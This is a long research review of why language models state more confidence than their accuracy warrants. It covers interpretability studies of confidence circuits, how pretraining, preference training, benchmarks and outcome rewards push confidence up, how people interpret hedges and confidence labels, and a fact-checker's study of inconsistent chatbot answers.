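Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high ratings for wrong answers. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its preference for high ratings as

preference = average score of high ratings − average score of low ratings

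where the scores are the logits the model gives to the first token of numbers such as 85 and 90, or 10 and 20.

They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and changed nothing else in the text. In some cases, the preference for high ratings fell sharply, which means the model favoured a high rating more for its own mistake than for the right answer. They used these cases to trace which parts of the network were responsible. Most were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same parts appeared for different sets of questions. Each network has more than 500,000 possible connections between its parts, and removing the 3,000 most important eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference.

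These parts seem to raise the rating of whatever answer the model has settled on, and they don't detect errors. In one example, Qwen had called Henry Feilden an architect, and the experiment replaced that with the right answer, "politician". The researchers then repeated the experiment with a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated one, "board game". Across the selected cases, the right answer lowered the preference by 8.5 on average, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated one by 8.7.

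Reducing their activity made the ratings much less overconfident. For Llama on PopQA, a moderate change cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063. A stronger change cut it to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. This suggests the stronger change brought the average rating closer to the accuracy but made the ratings less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also points to a late stage of the calculation, because training Llama 3 8B to state better-calibrated confidence mainly changed the last step, which turns hidden activity into the rating.

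### The same uncertainty in three formats

With trivia questions, researchers can't see exactly how much evidence a model has. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, avoided this by putting all the evidence in a short story. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. It must be in the blue box if the story rules out the other two, but it only might be there if the story rules out just the white one.

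Researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 stories, 300 of which left the answer open. The model could express uncertainty by using words such as "might", saying "I don't know", or giving a rating below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns, called features, and found 20 that were more active in uncertain cases and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". They tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

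| Way of expressing uncertainty | Wrongly certain answers when the story left the matter open | Tested errors that stronger features corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The features came from the wording test, but they also affected abstention, so they represent more than a preference for the word "might". They hardly affected the ratings, because the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% in those cases. The rating prompt may have made the model look worse than it was. The model had to give a rating without first giving an answer, so a 5 could also mean that it was sure the story left the matter open.

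Suppressing the 20 features linked to uncertainty, in stories where the model had rightly expressed uncertainty, reduced its success from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 features linked to certainty had no effect on its certain answers. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that the model is assertive by default and expresses doubt only when a small group of features overrides this. They strengthened the uncertainty features only where they already knew the model was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether strengthening them everywhere would add unwarranted doubt to other answers.

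### Self-monitoring without ratings

A model can learn from text how people talk about their confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested self-monitoring with games in which the model doesn't have to rate its confidence. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team scores best if the model hands its teammate the questions the teammate is more likely than it is to answer correctly.

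Ackerman compared these decisions with each model's results on the same questions in an earlier test. He controlled for simple cues such as topic and question length and, for some models, their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right earlier was at most 0.3 across 17 models. The correlation between choosing to answer and how concentrated the earlier answer probabilities were reached nearly 0.5. But the simple cues often predicted the decisions at least as well. Some models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. So a model may use both its internal confidence and something like the rare-name rule.

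In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has already answered and a message that its answer was wrong, but it doesn't see the answer. To be sure of changing its answer, it has to anticipate what it would otherwise choose. As a control, Ackerman told models that their answer had been lost. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told their answer was lost. Random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain this pattern. Even the best models made only about half of the changes they should have.

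Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, directly changed the internal state of Claude models by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust", and asked whether they detected an "injected thought". With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The same patterns didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

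The experiment didn't test confidence, and later work suggests that noticing a change and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its usable responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. In some layers, the injection made the model as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so part of the effect was a bias towards answering "yes" in this kind of conversation.

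Even when the two models said "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, and later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found similar hidden signals in other open models, but acknowledges that they may show only that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognizes it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a small amount of further training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, so models may detect more than they normally report.

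### How the findings fit together

Miao and Ungar describe a failure to read out information about accuracy, whereas the line-break experiments found that ratings come from an internal assessment. Both can be true if that assessment is only loosely related to accuracy, which would make the ratings a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The difference could also come from the different models and prompts used in the two studies.

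In the models tested, stated confidence is probably not just an imitation of how people talk, because changing a model's internal activity changes its abstentions, hedges and confidence ratings. But stated confidence only partly reflects the internal signal. Other parts of the network raise ratings whether or not the answer is right, and a rating already near its maximum hardly changes. How much a reader learns therefore depends on the format, and the stories suggest that a small model may convey doubt better with "might" than with a number.

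All the experiments here that changed confidence inside a network used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The evidence on GPT-4o comes only from its outputs, and the injection tests on Claude and the largest open models concerned concepts rather than confidence. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Such experiments on closed models depend on the companies that own them, because outside researchers can't change the models' internal activity.

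## Why does training make language models sound surer than they are?

Zhao and colleagues found parts of a network that raise its confidence rating for an answer whether or not the answer is right. Nobody designs these parts, so they must form during training. Several stages of training could make a model more confident, and the evidence is stronger for some stages than for others.

### Learning from authors who knew the answer

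Pretraining text comes mostly from people who knew, or thought they knew, what they were writing about. An obituary gives a date of birth without "probably" because the family supplied the date. Someone who doesn't know the date usually leaves it out, so written admissions of ignorance are rare. A model that has never seen a particular woman's birthday still learns from thousands of obituaries that "She was born on" is followed by a date. It may spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, which correctly reflects its lack of information, but the sentence it produces gives a single date in the same confident wording as an obituary.

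Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains no false statements. They compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half are of each kind. Roughly,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

This leaves out two terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities fit the training text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This share matters because it estimates how much is missing from the text.

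Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*. If "I don't know" is the answer to 30% of the questions about obscure birthdays in the text, a model that matches the text will say this 30% of the time and give a date the other 70%, nearly always the wrong one. The model learns how often people admit ignorance, but the questions they can't answer are different from the ones it can't answer.

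The theorem is about false statements, so it supports the claim about confident wording only indirectly. That claim is plausible, but it can't explain why post-trained models also have overconfident token probabilities, since pretrained models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated. The theorem also doesn't show that these errors are permanent. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, though it would fit the training text badly. Later training could therefore remove many of the errors, but some of it rewards confidence instead.

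### Raters who prefer confidence

In preference alignment, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. If raters dislike doubt, the reward model will learn to give responses that express it lower scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the human preferences used for this kind of training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

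In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses in which one was better. They made two copies of the same response and attached made-up confidence ratings, 7 to 10 on one copy and 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence rating, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair.

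The researchers then measured how this bias affects Llama 3 8B. The table gives the model's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. As in the results for Humanity's Last Exam, the average stated confidence is at most the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 92.6% | 0.59 |
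| Plus ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 17.3% | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| Plus preference training in which some prompts asked for a rating | 77.5% | 22.2% | 99.7% | 0.51 |

Ordinary preference training reduced the ECE here, as it did in nine of the twelve tests of this model, even though the paper concludes that such training harms calibration. Accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell, so the model's confidence probably rose slightly. When the reward model also scored responses containing ratings, the language model gave nearly every answer the top rating, and its ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

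This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can spread to the language model, at least for a small model in 2024. Preference training also seems to affect internal confidence, since one of Nakkiran and colleagues' model families lost its calibration after that step. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts more broadly that training on human feedback rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the reward models still mostly preferred the better response when no ratings were attached.

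### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and making a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

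p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance scores +0.2, so the model should give it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors, so an invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

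The *Nature* version adds experiments on OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. Its results for two OpenAI models show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that guessing has no cost | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
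| o4-mini, told that guessing has no cost | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models are given only the question, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors. Once both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. In one experiment, models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method.

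The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how far it explains the behaviour of real models. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, designs and training methods, as well as which models companies release. Their experiments show what the scores reward, but not how much the scores changed any model's training. In a talk about the earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to their argument, because OpenAI released it even though its caution lowered its accuracy.

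Bad incentives in benchmarks can't be the whole explanation either. If models guessed only because they treated errors as unpenalized, telling them the penalty should stop them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule along with each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to act on good estimates.

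### Rewards for the final answer alone

Reasoning models get much of their training from problems whose answers a program can check. A right final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reward is the same whether the model says it is 50% or 99% sure, so it does nothing to correct an inaccurate confidence rating.

Such rewards can also distort internal confidence. Suppose that on one kind of problem, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model has no way to distinguish the two cases. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always gives A will be right in 60%, so training favours it. The model then gives the same answer every time it is asked, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining has the opposite effect, because a model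 that gave B a probability of zero would have an enormous loss whenever B was right.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training encourages guessing and can concentrate a model's probability on a single response. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in claiming that the reward is highest only when all the probability is on one correct response, since any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward. It argues more convincingly that if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, training that makes right answers more common will also raise average confidence.

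They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and measuring its confidence on the 2024 AIME competition. The average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

Since ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, Ma and colleagues also report a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although better accuracy alone would have lowered it, which is fairly strong evidence that confidence grew too much. However, the result comes from one small model and one set of competition problems. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, which needs its own training (covered in a later section).

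### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Other research seems to show the opposite. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer as asked, such as those with false premises or missing information. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average.

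These two results are compatible because a model can become better at rating the answers it gives while becoming less willing to withhold one. Training on problems with checkable answers gives it little practice at declining, since every problem has an answer and declining earns no reward. Yona and colleagues similarly suggest that training for long reasoning teaches models to finish a line of thought rather than abstain.

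The conflict with Ma and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They compared the same model before and after training that rewarded only correct answers, and they used it without extended reasoning. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't. Long reasoning gives a model something to base its confidence rating on. If it has tried three methods and got three different results, those results are in the text before it states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and that prompting ordinary models to reason this way also improved theirs. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning itself, and a reward for correct answers can still push confidence up. Some of the improvement in ECE may also come from higher accuracy.

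### Do users want decisive answers?

One defence of current training is that people want confident answers. A chatbot that often said "I don't know" would be less useful, and its users might switch to a competitor. Abstaining does lose some right answers. Yona and colleagues compared leading models on a revised version of SimpleQA. Most declined few questions and made many errors, while those that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers.

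However, raters can prefer decisive answers without wanting wrong ones, since a rater who can't check two answers can see that one is hedged but not that the other is false. The value of a guess also depends on its purpose. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They suggest stating in the question how serious an error would be, so that a model can learn to guess when errors matter little and abstain when they matter more. They acknowledge that real users rarely state this, so a model would still have to judge it from the context.

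Yona and colleagues reply that a model can give its best guess and say that it is unsure, instead of answering confidently or not at all. The user then still gets the information. This answers the objection only if the model hedges selectively.

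## What do people infer from the confidence they see?

A hedge helps only if readers understand it roughly as intended, which studies of ordinary language give reason to doubt. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects people's estimates of the probabilities behind common phrases. In a 1967 study, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the estimates for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. "Possible" is even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

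People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event it describes is common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are severe. "A delay is likely" therefore suggests a higher probability for a train that is often late than for one that is usually on time. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that readers agree well enough on five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to support standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. The five include "possible", so these scales can't require very close agreement.

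Even when confidence is given as an exact percentage, people can disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight users aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of chatbot answers with labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. In a faithful report, the number would mean roughly how likely the model is to give the same answer again, which differs from all of these interpretations.

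### How wording affects trust

People respond strongly to how confidence is worded. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". This was a simulated trivia task without real model outputs, so people had little besides the phrase to judge by.

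Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to accept them. Warren and colleagues add that the effect depended heavily on the hedge's wording.

Real answers usually include an explanation too. Steyvers and colleagues tested how people judge such answers in two experiments with 301 participants in total. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the effects may differ for current models. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's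 internal confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities for the exam questions and from P(True) for the trivia.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had told the models to write as if they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". In the table, the last row for each measure shows the estimated result if that wording matched the model's internal confidence.

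| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC of internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC of readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC of readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

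Readers who saw default explanations were far too confident in the answers to the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover every level of internal confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

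The loss of discrimination is harder to explain this way. For all three models, the internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, while readers did only slightly better than chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers than people who didn't.

### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical evidence favoured there being no real difference between the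 two.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, saw a similar effect with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. They showed 27 people the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

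Explanations did help with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI in this experiment answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanations still found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. This is probably because readers can check a written argument against a written question, while a description of a visual pattern gives them less to check. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

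Seeing the AI's probability for every option didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on either task. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right. Readers can therefore learn more from a good argument than from a number, though a longer explanation isn't necessarily a better argument.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used the ratings from their second experiment to simulate a system whose wording followed its internal confidence, though no participant actually used such a system. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to answers with an internal confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to those above 75%. They then kept only the ratings from people who happened to have seen the answer with its assigned wording.

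For GPT-3.5, this closed about 70% of the gap in ECE between readers and the model's internal confidence, and about 65% of the gap in AUROC. For PaLM 2, it closed about half of the ECE gap and a third of the AUROC gap. For GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, but only half of the AUROC gap closed.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC 0.649, both still better than with default explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure, and the results were similar.

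Better judgements of the AI didn't lead to better answers. People who answered the exam questions themselves agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped people recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Outside an experiment, they could look the answer up or ask someone, so knowing it was doubtful would be more useful.

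A hedge also has to appear on the answers that are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI model chose and placed one, but the participants couldn't see which piece it had placed. When they read only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge in cases they knew to be wrong. With these additions, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

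A real system can only estimate which of its moves are wrong. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty estimates, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model's estimates separate right moves from wrong ones, as well as on how readily it hedges.

### Labels next to an answer

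A product could show confidence outside the text, as a label or percentage. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But one of the least common ways they checked an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it provided.

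The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. For example, one recommended watering a snake plant every day. The screenshot showed a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

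People rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

The type of indicator also had a small effect on trust. Percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment, although most people in the interviews had preferred them to labels because they seemed more exact. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust and the type of indicator had no detectable effect.

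Confidence labels may still be useful even though the effect disappeared. Every type except the source icons alone combined high and low confidence, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after high confidence and by 0.41 after low confidence, and high confidence on a wrong answer was especially damaging. But high confidence had also produced more favourable ratings initially, so at least part of the larger fall may have been the loss of that advantage.

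A more important limitation is that the researchers assigned high and low confidence labels without regard to whether the answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that a label can change a first impression, but not whether accurate labels would help people over many answers.

### Confidence that the AI never stated

People attribute confidence to an AI even when it doesn't say how confident it is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. Both sets of choices were generated from the same data, so the robot and the person were equally accurate and equally fast. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the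 person's at 46.

The difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the robot and called it a computer algorithm (57 against 48). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. People were also more willing to change their choice on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

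Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and infer the machines' confidence from that. They first showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55. The agents they tested were simple classifiers or imaginary robots, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots. But the results suggest that a chatbot's reputation for accuracy could make an unhedged answer seem more confident than the same sentence from a person.

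Having an answer available can also change whether people admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose six questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, all about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer.

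In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments that didn't pay people for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 with AI. The AI group gave fewer right answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

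Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made those with access to an AI consult it less and answer more accurately, but had less effect on their willingness to decline to answer. When reminders of the payment appeared with every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The gap also appeared when the advice came up automatically instead of on request.

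Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants could not have known that the researchers had selected questions the AI would fail. Several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to trust the advice. The experiments show that people seldom keep their own doubt once an AI offers an answer, but not how often this does harm, since nobody tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right.

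### Learning to correct for overconfidence

People might learn from experience how much to discount an AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had judged most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After every round, participants learned whether their judgement was correct.

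The AI was right half the time in every group, but how its confidence related to its accuracy differed between groups. In the reversed condition, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

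Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for the probability v that a participant gives to the AI being right, when the AI states confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to changes in the AI's confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong.

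By Li and Steyvers's average estimates, participants first treated the overconfident AI's stated 60% as a chance of about 70%, but by the end they treated it as about 32%. Their reading of a stated 90% rose from about 86% to about 99%. They had come to trust the AI less overall but pay more attention to differences in its confidence.

Many people couldn't make this adjustment when the scale was reversed. In that group, 44% didn't get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, they mostly ignored the AI's confidence instead of interpreting it in reverse.

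Learning to interpret the AI's confidence was easier in the experiment than it would be with a chatbot. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's confidence worked could have judged its answers with 97% accuracy. Language models' stated confidence is much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 95% for nearly everything and is right 60% of the time, a user can learn to read "95%" as 60%, but can't learn from it which answers to doubt.

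People also rarely get such feedback in everyday use. They often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they may find out much later, or never, whether the chatbot was right. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder under these conditions. What users learn about one subject may not apply to another, since the confidence behind a model's hedges varies between sets of questions.

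Users can get feedback by checking answers, but in the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% of people checked only some answers. A user who checks only the answers that look doubtful will seldom find errors in confident answers, and may conclude that confident answers are nearly always right.

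## What does overconfidence look like in products people use?

News reports often call chatbots "confidently wrong", but many show only that the chatbot was wrong. After three hikers got stranded on Mount Shasta in California, the county sheriff said that Google's Gemini had advised them to bring much less food and water than they needed. Financial Express presents this as a case of a chatbot being confidently wrong, but it doesn't quote the advice, which may have included a warning to check with local rangers.

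To show that a chatbot's error was overconfident, we need to know how it worded the answer or what it answered when asked again. An unhedged answer is overconfident if it goes beyond the available evidence, or if the chatbot gives a different unhedged answer the next day. A single unhedged error is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated chatbot will sometimes be wrong when it sounds sure.

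### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* provides both kinds of evidence. The British fact-checking charity published it in October 2026 as the first in a series of reports on chatbots. Every day for ten weeks from mid-July, the charity put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers on five qualities, including consistency over time and transparency, which covered, among other things, whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

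Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. The errors often involved facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, gives several examples:

- Several chatbots correctly answered on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they answered 2022.
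- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

The football answers are the best evidence of overconfidence, because the right answer stayed the same for the whole ten weeks. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. So people who got a wrong answer had no warning that they might get a different one on another day. A chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days, so the changing answers don't necessarily mean that the model itself was unsure.

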